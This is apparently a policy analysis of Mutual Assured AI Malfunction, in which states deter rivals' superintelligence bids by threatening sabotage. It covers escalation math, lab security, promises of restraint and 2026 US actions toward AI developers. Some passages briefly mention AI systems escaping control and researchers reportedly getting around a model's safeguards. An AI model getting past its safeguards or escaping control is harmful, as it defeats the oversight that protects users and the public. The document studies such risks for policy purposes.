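An attacker needs a much less certain forecast to justify a covert cyberattack than a missile strike. The table below uses invented figures, in which a war is as bad as domination (D = L = 1,000) and every attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 10.

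| Attack | Chance it stops the project (p) | Chance of war (q) | Forecast needed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 0.3 | 0.02 | Above 0.10 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 0.2 | Above 0.42 |
| Missile strikes | 0.8 | 0.5 | Above 0.64 |

If 32 percent of the spies' alarms are right, as in the earlier example, and every real bid would lead to domination, a covert cyberattack is worthwhile but the two open attacks are not. A leader who thought domination was ten times worse than war (D = 10,000) would strike on much weaker evidence, because missile strikes would be worthwhile once r exceeded 0.064. The argument about escalation therefore depends partly on how much leaders would fear domination.

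IAPS expects China to be much less willing to use the more severe methods. Its list covers, in rising order of severity, cyberattacks, hiring American criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles, and using nuclear weapons, including high-altitude explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. Rival states already hack each other routinely, but bombing another country's civilian AI projects would be a radical change. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, however, one more attack on American soil could be less shocking.

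Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, among the earliest critics of MAIM, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja call such threats self-defense, but the rival may not see them that way when it decides whether to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja point to the gradual steps of the escalation ladder. They also suggest that without such a scheme, a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

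This reply works for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. States have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. It works less well for missile strikes. Even Iran, though much weaker than the United States, bombed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 during their war. China could retaliate far more heavily, and unlike Iran it has nuclear weapons.

### The 2026 exchange over Chinese data centers

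*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS on August 27, 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes, who works at CNAS and was a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report. One of its nine recommendations is that American officials hold an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others include opening diplomatic channels with China and tracking progress toward AGI with better technical measures.

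An exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might persuade officials that there is no good time to launch one. Wilkins reported that the body of the report discusses bombing but the recommendations do not mention it. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

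The options in Stokes's report included preventive strikes before China had AGI. At an online event on September 3, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site. He also acknowledged that the United States had for decades not organized its intelligence services to steal technological secrets. American leaders might therefore have to decide whether to strike with the kind of poor information that Arnold worries about.

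William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said it would be extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future. He warned that a strike could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

On September 5, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied in an article for Phoenix, a Chinese news site. According to 何, Hu wrote that China should treat a military strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region and against targets in the mainland United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of very heavy losses would deter an American attack.

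If American leaders were certain that China would retaliate in this way, q would be 1 for missile strikes. With the figures in the table, r would then have to exceed 1.26, which is impossible, so even a perfect forecast would not justify a strike. IAPS notes that the United States could likewise publicly commit to severe retaliation for attacks on its own AI projects. Either country could therefore greatly weaken the other's threat by credibly promising to retaliate.

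Hu's promise binds nobody, because he is a commentator who no longer edits the newspaper. Stokes did not speak for the US government either, and 华侨网 acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision. Neither government is known to have adopted a policy of attacking the other's AI data centers or of going to war over such an attack.

When Hu wrote, the two governments were meanwhile preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety. President Trump and President Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hu's exchange is evidence that people close to policy on both sides have started to think about strikes, and that some of them expect a strike to start a war, but it is weak evidence of what either president would do.

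### Whether sabotage would cost the rival enough

Even a believable threat may not deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state which halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. David Abecassis of MIRI doubted that an attack on an AI project would harm a determined rival enough to stop it from racing.

This objection is too strong, because a state could respect the red line without giving up AI. If the threat applies only to an intelligence recursion, the state can keep its chatbots, its military software and most of its research. An attack that destroyed its data centers would put all of that at risk.

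The objection is much stronger against covert sabotage, which may damage only the forbidden project. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state, and that an attempt to build it costs 100 and has a 50 percent chance of success without interference. The state's ordinary AI services in the same data centers are worth another 300. If covert sabotage is certain to be tried but works only 30 percent of the time, the attempt is still worth 0.7 × 500 − 100 = 250, and the state goes ahead. Missile strikes that work 80 percent of the time would reduce this to 0.2 × 500 − 100 = 0. They would also cause an expected loss of 0.8 × 300 = 240 in ordinary services, so the state would be better off obeying.

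Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs threats that are both severe enough to deter a rival and believable. States will probably be willing to carry out covert sabotage, but it may be too mild to deter a rival that badly wants superintelligence. Missile strikes would do enough damage, but a rival may not believe that anyone would launch them. An open cyberattack that disabled data centers for months might avoid both problems, but nobody knows whether a state could carry one out without the victim treating it like a missile strike.

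Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats make even a determined rival spend money on protection and may also steer it toward less dangerous methods. This is probably right, but it lowers the aim from preventing a bid to slowing it. They still expect a full program of gradual escalation to deter in practice, which is plausible if each side believes the other will take the next step.

### Whether superintelligence brings dominance

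All of this assumes that the winner would gain an enormous advantage. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country dominance. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and it would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. This might sometimes fail. The argument is persuasive about AGI, but MAIM concerns superintelligence, which would be much more capable and might solve some of these practical problems itself.

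Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. To dominate a nuclear power safely, the leading state would have to disable nearly all of its rival's weapons before the rival realized what was happening. IAPS doubts that even an early superintelligence could manage this. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and even swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss some. An attack that disabled 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal would still leave 30 warheads.

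Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no single weapon is decisive. They worry about a state that keeps inventing and deploying new weapons much faster than its rivals can respond. Such a state could eventually defeat a nuclear arsenal, but building the weapons would take time, and a rival could see some of them coming. The rival could also use that time to threaten something worse than sabotage.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in a separate critique, doubted that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the United States starts automated research six months before China and its research becomes ten times faster. By the time China starts, the United States will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.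 But if China can steal the new models during those six months, it may never fall that far behind. IAPS adds that China might still struggle to compete with stolen models because it has less computing power.

The objection about dominance does not apply to loss of control. A state could fear that a rival's AI system would escape everyone's control, even if it was sure the rival could never use the system to rule the world. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance of power.

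The attacking state has to act on its beliefs about these dangers, which may be wrong. A government that does not expect superintelligence to matter will not threaten anyone over it, and MAIM will fail. One that wrongly expects to lose everything may attack a harmless project. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. If that is still true, China is currently less likely to carry out the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

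The leading state could try to make its success less frightening. IAPS considers an American promise not to overthrow China's government, perhaps written into the rules the AI follows. But once the United States had overwhelming power, nobody could force it to keep the promise.

Mueller, one of MAIM's early critics at RAND, has since helped develop a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with the ability to respond. A country confident that it could survive a rival getting AGI first would have much less reason to attack because of a forecast.

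### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

There is a little evidence about how people might choose when faced with such a forecast. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior American officials. Their staffs offered them courses of action, someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the group had to recommend a response to the president.

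In the first turn, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said its model had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for direct government support.

The participants had trouble judging whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether an American company that wanted the government's help was right about its own model. This supports Arnold's objection, because even officials who could talk to the company were unsure what it had built. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

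Their recommendations depended on their beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

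Participants also often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations. Some saw a chance to give American labs access to sensitive or even classified data. These are ways to speed up American AI development, so officials who learn of a rival's bid may not think first of sabotage. Speeding up could also produce the race that MAIM is meant to avoid.

The exercise is modest evidence because its players did not face the consequences of a real war, and it examined American decisions rather than Chinese ones. RAND's Rich Girven describes the whole policy field as "still largely speculative." But the exercise does suggest that officials would disagree about how much a country could gain from advanced AI, just when MAIM requires them to make a believable threat.

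### One estimate of the odds

IAPS is unusual in estimating probabilities for the argument. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

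He gives reasons for the last figure. Most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But American hawks might see backing down as surrender. China has also issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so the United States might mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

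Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work roughly as predicted. The three figures are one researcher's judgment from 2025. Raising each by 10 percentage points would increase the result to 39 percent, and lowering each by 10 points would reduce it to 15 percent.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down. A policy that makes sabotage more likely raises both this risk and the chance of success. For example, if the second figure rose from 60 to 80 percent, the chance that the United States backs down would rise from 25 to 34 percent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down would rise from 17 to 22 percent.

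## Whether AI projects can be both well defended and open to sabotage

Government security partnerships could lower Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chance of working. He puts the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If better defenses cut that to 20 percent and his other two figures stayed the same, his estimate for MAIM would fall from about 25 percent to about 8 percent.

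The two proposals conflict because a partnership succeeds when foreign hackers and spies cannot get into a lab, but MAIM works only while a rival state can still disable what the lab is building.

### How better security could start a race

Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state if it succeeds, and costs the state 50 if a rival sabotages it. If s is the chance of successful sabotage, the bid is worthwhile when

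100(1 − s) − 50s > 0

which is true when s is below two thirds. At s = 0.8 the result is −20, and the state holds back. If a security partnership cuts s to 0.2, the result is 70, and the state races.

A small improvement in security may change nothing, since s = 0.7 still gives −5. But lowering s further to 0.6 gives 10, which is enough to start a race. Neither government can measure s, so neither would know how close s was to that point.

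The American AI industry is trying to make its labs more secure. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that she helps lead. It aims to give American labs the option of reaching SL5, the highest security level, by about May 2028. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that fully automated AI research could arrive at about the same time. The strongest defenses could therefore be ready just when MAIM depends on the labs being vulnerable to sabotage.

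The original MAIM paper recommends protecting labs against thieves and rogue actors, but not so heavily that rival states can no longer stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja later advised states to avoid only defenses that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, which leaves open how much protection is acceptable.

### Guarding the weights but not the buildings

One way to reconcile the proposals is to protect model weights from theft while leaving data centers open to attack. This is possible to a degree, because some defenses stop only thieves and others stop only saboteurs.

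| Defense | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Capping how fast data can leave the machines | Makes it harder | Little |
| Vetting staff | Makes it harder | Makes it harder |
| Fixing flaws in software | Makes it harder | Makes it harder |
| Air defenses and underground buildings | Little | Make it harder |
| Backup copies of a model at other sites | Give thieves another target | Make recovery easier |

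A developer could guard against theft by capping data transfers and still leave itself open to attack by doing without air defenses. But vetting staff and patching software are a large part of any security program, and they keep out both thieves and saboteurs. A spy who can copy the weights can often corrupt the training run too. If the developer shuts out the spy, a rival can still attack the power supply, the cooling and the building, but it can no longer sabotage the project quietly, so MAIM would lose the lowest and safest steps of its escalation ladder.

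Theft may also make a standoff calmer. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A rival that can copy a model has less reason to bomb the data center that produced it, so perfect protection for the weights could make a frightened rival more dangerous. This is still a poor argument for tolerating theft, since the thief benefits and the stolen model can spread to others.

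### Keeping out criminals but not great powers

Another option is to build defenses that stop criminals and terrorists but not the most capable states. This option fits the original MAIM paper best. Governments can bargain with one another over AI, but terrorists have little to lose from a threat to their data centers, so labs have to keep terrorists out. On RAND's scale, a lab would aim for about SL3 rather than a higher level.

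A lab cannot limit a security flaw to intruders with particular motives. A flaw that would let Chinese intelligence stop a dangerous project in 2028 would also let it copy an ordinary product today. Criminals who work with state hackers may learn about the flaw, and smaller states such as North Korea may find it themselves. The lab would have to keep its defenses weak enough for Beijing to breach but strong enough to stop everyone else, even as every attacker's skills improved.

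This option also undermines another part of the strategy Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed, keeping the American AI industry competitive. A lab at SL3 would probably lose its best models to any leading intelligence service that wanted them.

### Relying on missiles once cyber defenses hold

A state could also accept that hackers will no longer get in, and rely on the threat of physical attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would be "dangerously unstable." They expect large AI projects, perhaps with state backing, to become much harder to hack or infiltrate. A lab could use huge numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs, which might leave missiles as the only threat.

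The figures from the discussion of escalation show how this could happen. The rival loses 1,000 from domination, 1,000 from war, and 10 from making any attack. Suppose it thinks the project has a 70 percent chance of leading to domination, and that better cyber defenses cut the success rate of both kinds of cyberattack by 90 percent.

| Attack | Value to the rival before hardening | Value after hardening |
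|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 180 | −9 |
| Open cyberattack | 140 | −175 |
| Missile strikes | 50 | 50 |

Before the lab improved its defenses, the rival's best choice was to hack it quietly. Afterward, the only worthwhile attack was a missile strike. But if the rival were only 50 percent sure, a missile strike would be worth −110, so the rival would not attack at all. Cyber defenses therefore make peace more likely when the rival is moderately worried, but war more likely when it is very worried.

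Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The state fires missiles at the building and risks a nuclear war. They add that even imperfect defenses can create this danger, as long as one frightened state cannot break in or its hackers cannot do enough damage. They also note that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars that involved leading cyber powers.

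MIRI has similar doubts about today's sabotage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. If these games are realistic, s may already be below two thirds for anything short of missiles. Better security would then weaken MAIM's deterrent less than the simple example suggests, because the deterrent was already weaker than the example assumes.

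Missiles may not be reliable either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even if a rival needed to destroy only one site, it would have to know which one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds. They point out that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war and say they cannot determine which risk is greater.

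### Whether a company would leave itself exposed

AI companies are open to sabotage today without having agreed to be. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that fixing all the weaknesses soon would take time and effort that companies would rather spend on competing. Under MAIM, by contrast, a company would have to stay open to sabotage even after it could protect itself better.

If leaving a $30 billion data center exposed to sabotage adds two percentage points to the annual chance of losing it, that raises the expected annual loss by $600 million. A company that could remove the added risk for $200 million a year would do so, and its investors and insurers would ask why if it did not.

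The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is only a limited precedent. The two superpowers agreed to restrict their own defenses, whereas an AI agreement would restrict how private owners may protect their property.

Companies would probably accept some forms of exposure. A rule that data centers must stand above ground, far from cities, would cost many of them little, and foreign governments could use satellites to check that they obeyed it. But no company is likely to voluntarily accept a rule against repairing known software flaws, because criminals could use the same flaws. Such a rule would also make the government contradict itself, with the NSA helping a lab fix its flaws while another agency ordered the lab to leave some unfixed.

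A foreign state could try to keep a company's AI project open to sabotage without the company's consent. The reader who defended MAIM suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center. Such construction is slow and visible, so the state would have time to object before training began.

Hendrycks and Khoja would count such hardening as a sign of hostile intent. It has been weaker evidence since Iran bombed commercial data centers, because owners now have an ordinary reason to protect them. Suppose that one in five large projects is a bid for dominance, and that all of these bids harden their data centers. If only 10 percent of the other projects do the same, 71 percent of hardened projects are bids for dominance. If half of the others do, only 33 percent are, and a state that treated every underground data center as a threat would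 be wrong about two-thirds of them.

### Protection by threat of retaliation

Harding's proposed declaration conflicts with MAIM even if the company's defenses stay weak, because it promises decisive force in response to the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

In the racing example, s is the chance that the rival attacks times the chance that the attack works. If an attack would work 80 percent of the time and the rival is certain to try, s is 0.8 and the United States holds back. If the threat of war leaves only a 25 percent chance that the rival will try, s falls to 0.2 and the United States races, even though the lab's security is no better. The reader who defended MAIM called this "effective hardening" and considered it a plausible but destabilizing option.

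Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which the United States would commit itself to massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its AI projects, and hide its progress so that a rival would not know where or when to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. They also say it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. A rival would fear that outcome, so the policy would give it more reason to attack while making an attack harder. The United States has arguably adopted part of this policy already by hinting at a nuclear response to the worst cyberattacks.

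The government could try to keep both policies by exempting sabotage of projects that cross the red line from its threat to retaliate. But a president could hardly announce that foreign powers may attack certain American companies. If the exemption were secret, the companies would think they had protection they lacked, and the public would expect retaliation that officials had privately ruled out.

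A more workable exemption would cover only states that had accepted common limits on AI in a treaty. They would settle their disputes under the treaty's rules, and the declaration would apply to everyone else, including Iran and criminal groups. This would preserve protection against most attackers, but only after the United States and China had reached the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

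### Promises of restraint

A rival has less reason to sabotage a well-defended project if it does not expect the owner to use the results against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it became strong enough to do so easily. The United States would not have to stop developing AI or give up its lead to do this.

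The model is a game in which the United States sends a signal and its rival then decides whether to start a war that would hurt both countries. If the rival holds back, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. The rival doesn't know if it is dealing with a restrained government, which gains nothing extra from domination, or an aggressive one, which gains a large amount V.

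Suppose V, the value of domination, is 1,000. If the United States would lose 200 in reputation by breaking a public promise, an aggressive government would still gain 800 by breaking it. Such a government would keep the promise only if breaking it meant losing at least V. Spending 200 at the outset would not help, because that money is gone whatever the government does later, and domination is still worth 1,000. An aggressive government would also spend the 200 to avoid a war, so the rival could not tell from the spending which kind of government it faced.

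Advanced AI makes the problem worse in two ways. A penalty that looks heavy today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change, particularly once they have power that nobody has held before.

#### Measures the United States could take now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, because none would be enough alone. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could restrict the secrecy rules that let the Pentagon limit information about its most sensitive weapons programs to a few legislators.

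Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but such a law would be hard to draft. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Some of these measures could also backfire, because a rival might take new rules about AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

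These measures apply mainly to the government, although companies hold the models. Patell and Guest reply that the government, not the companies, would threaten other countries, probably with technology it had bought. Rivals may also see little difference between a company and its government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company now called Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

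#### Chips held abroad

A stronger and more speculative measure is to put something valuable under another country's control. For example, the United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not wait to get them back before breaking its promise.

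This arrangement would restore some of the exposure that MAIM requires, and in a better form, because the host would destroy the chips in response to an actual US attack rather than a foreign intelligence service's forecast. However, it is hard to decide how many chips would be enough, and an overwhelmingly powerful country might retake them by force. Patell and Guest think a host that acted quickly could reduce that danger, since the United States would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

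They also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically lock important American assets after an American first strike. Both would need to be very hard to fool, and both would require the United States to give up a degree of sovereignty that the researchers think it is very unlikely to surrender today.

#### How much a promise could achieve

A rival cannot easily check a promise about what AI systems will refuse to do. Anyone with access to the weights can remove many of the safeguards using few resources, and a secret data center could hold a model with none. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

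Patell and Guest concede that it would be very hard to demonstrate restraint to a rival certain of both American dominance and American hostility. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of either. The missile example supports their view. A strike was worth 50 to a rival that was 70 percent sure the project would lead to domination. If American promises reduced that to 60 percent, a strike would be worth −30, and hacking would still not be worthwhile against the better cyber defenses. A promise that the rival only partly believes could therefore let a country defend its labs without provoking missile strikes.

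Such promises do less for a rival that mainly fears losing control of AI, because American goodwill would not prevent an accident.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each pledge not to attack the other's AI projects, and that both hide, disperse and harden their own. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become open war because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would similarly make the AI industry more resilient without trying to slow AI progress.

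Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja partly about security and partly about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects it to come gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly finds itself helpless. If he is right, strong defenses are reassuring because they remove the temptation to attack first. But a pledge and a well-defended lab will not reassure a rival that expects to lose everything within months. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as the facts, but says leaders in neither country currently seem to expect such a sudden change.

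### Deterrence shared among several states

The racing example has only one potential saboteur. Suppose that better security leaves each rival only a 40 percent chance of disabling a project. Against one rival, the bid is worth 40 and the state races. If three rivals would each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent, so the bid is worth about −18 and the state holds back. A lab could therefore be fairly secure against any single country but still vulnerable to several.

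The drawback of having many states watch a project is that any one of them could attack it by mistake. If ten states watched a harmless project and each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65 percent.

Some supporters of MAIM therefore want states to act together. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few closely monitored sites, and its members would share control of a switch that could turn the chips off. Using the switch might require the agreement of 30 percent of members, or three out of ten. If each member had a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least three would do so is about 7 percent. If each had a 60 percent chance of recognizing a real bid, at least three would recognize it about 99 percent of the time. These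 figures assume that members judge independently. In practice many would rely on the same American or Chinese intelligence, so the advantage would be smaller.

A shared off switch comes closest to making a lab both well defended and possible to stop. The lab's engineers could fix every vulnerability they found, because other states would no longer need those vulnerabilities for sabotage. Security would matter even more, since a hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down much of the world's AI.

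The switch would also have to work early enough. MIRI recommends drawing red lines around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research inside a lab. Red lines this early would delay some of AI's benefits. Such control would probably also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and methods for training across many sites will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary.

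Enforcement is the hardest part. A government could send soldiers into a site on its own territory and disconnect the switch. The other members would then have to choose between sanctions and force, as they would under MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor binding international agreements but find few concrete proposals for enforcing them on major powers. The United States would also have to let a minority of foreign governments shut down its most valuable companies' machines, which is far more than it has asked those companies to accept from their own government.

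## What the state may demand in return, and who answers for a protected company

Protecting a company can make it careless, because people take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A government that shields AI developers therefore has a reason to ask for something in return. In 2026 the US government began to claim a say over their models before it had promised them much protection.

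### How protection changes a company's choices

Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent annual chance of an attack that would cost it $1 billion. A security measure that costs $60 million a year would stop half of such attacks. The measure would save the company an expected $100 million a year, so the company buys it. If government insurance pays half of any loss, the measure saves the company only $50 million a year, so the company does not buy it. The expected loss doubles to $200 million a year, and the public pays half.

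A threat of retaliation can have a similar effect. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 5 percent, the same measure saves only $25 million, so the company has less reason to pay for it. Skipping it may even be sensible, since there are fewer attacks to stop. But once the government has promised to retaliate, any attack that succeeds could draw the country into a war, which gives the public more reason to want strong defenses.

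Protection could also draw companies to riskier sites, such as the Gulf. If a protected developer expected Washington to deal with the consequences, it might be more willing to provoke a rival, for example by automating its research close to a red line.

Moral hazard is probably weakest for stolen model weights, because no government can restore a company's lead. It is stronger for buildings and chips, which insurance can pay to replace. Harding's plan to leave the protected companies unnamed would reduce moral hazard, since a company that doesn't know whether it is covered cannot rely on being rescued.

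### What the state could ask for

Insurers deal with moral hazard by inspecting buildings, requiring locks and leaving the customer with part of the loss. A government could attach similar conditions to its protection.

| Condition | What it guards against | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Saving money on defenses | RAND's option of enforced standards; IFP's plan, in part |
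| Inspection | Hidden weaknesses or hidden projects | RAND's enforced option; MAIM |
| Limits on siting | Building where an attack would do most harm | MAIM, which wants sites far from cities |
| A say over releases and projects | Models that endanger others or alarm a rival | MAIM, for automated research; the Trump administration, in practice |

MAIM requires the most from companies because it depends on a government being able to stop its own companies. The June memorandum on security partnerships sets no minimum standard, and Harding focuses on what the government would give companies.

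The government could limit siting without banning it, by publishing which regions its promise of protection covers and letting companies build elsewhere at their own risk. It could also make a protected developer post a bond to back its security promises, like the one in the August 2026 program for hacking criminal groups but far larger.

### The June order and the 18-day shutdown

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which AI models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing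 of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

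*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the directive to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and Lutnick's letter followed within about a day. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

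The government relied on export control law. It is unsettled whether that law covers a foreigner using a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required," according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

There is a case for letting officials act this fast. If a model can find serious flaws in software and its safeguards fail, attackers could use it during a long hearing. But the government published no evidence, and its remedy cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers, proportionate remedies and safeguards against capture by industry. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic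 as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the state should decide to stop a release than about whether it may do so.

### Licensing in practice

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies and organizations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. In August, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

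The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He says it remains unclear, among other things, which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

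The label is plausible because a developer that watched Anthropic lose two models for 18 days has a strong reason to volunteer, regardless of the order's terms on licenses. But while the text is secret, nobody outside the process can confirm how much choice companies have.

Secret conditions are a poor basis for a bargain over protection, because a startup cannot meet conditions it has not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the rules and that most open-source developers were left out of the preview.

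### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's military contracts is a harsher example of what the government may demand. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

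On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

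The Pentagon argued that commanders need to know a tool will work when they order its use, and officials did not want a supplier to hold a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

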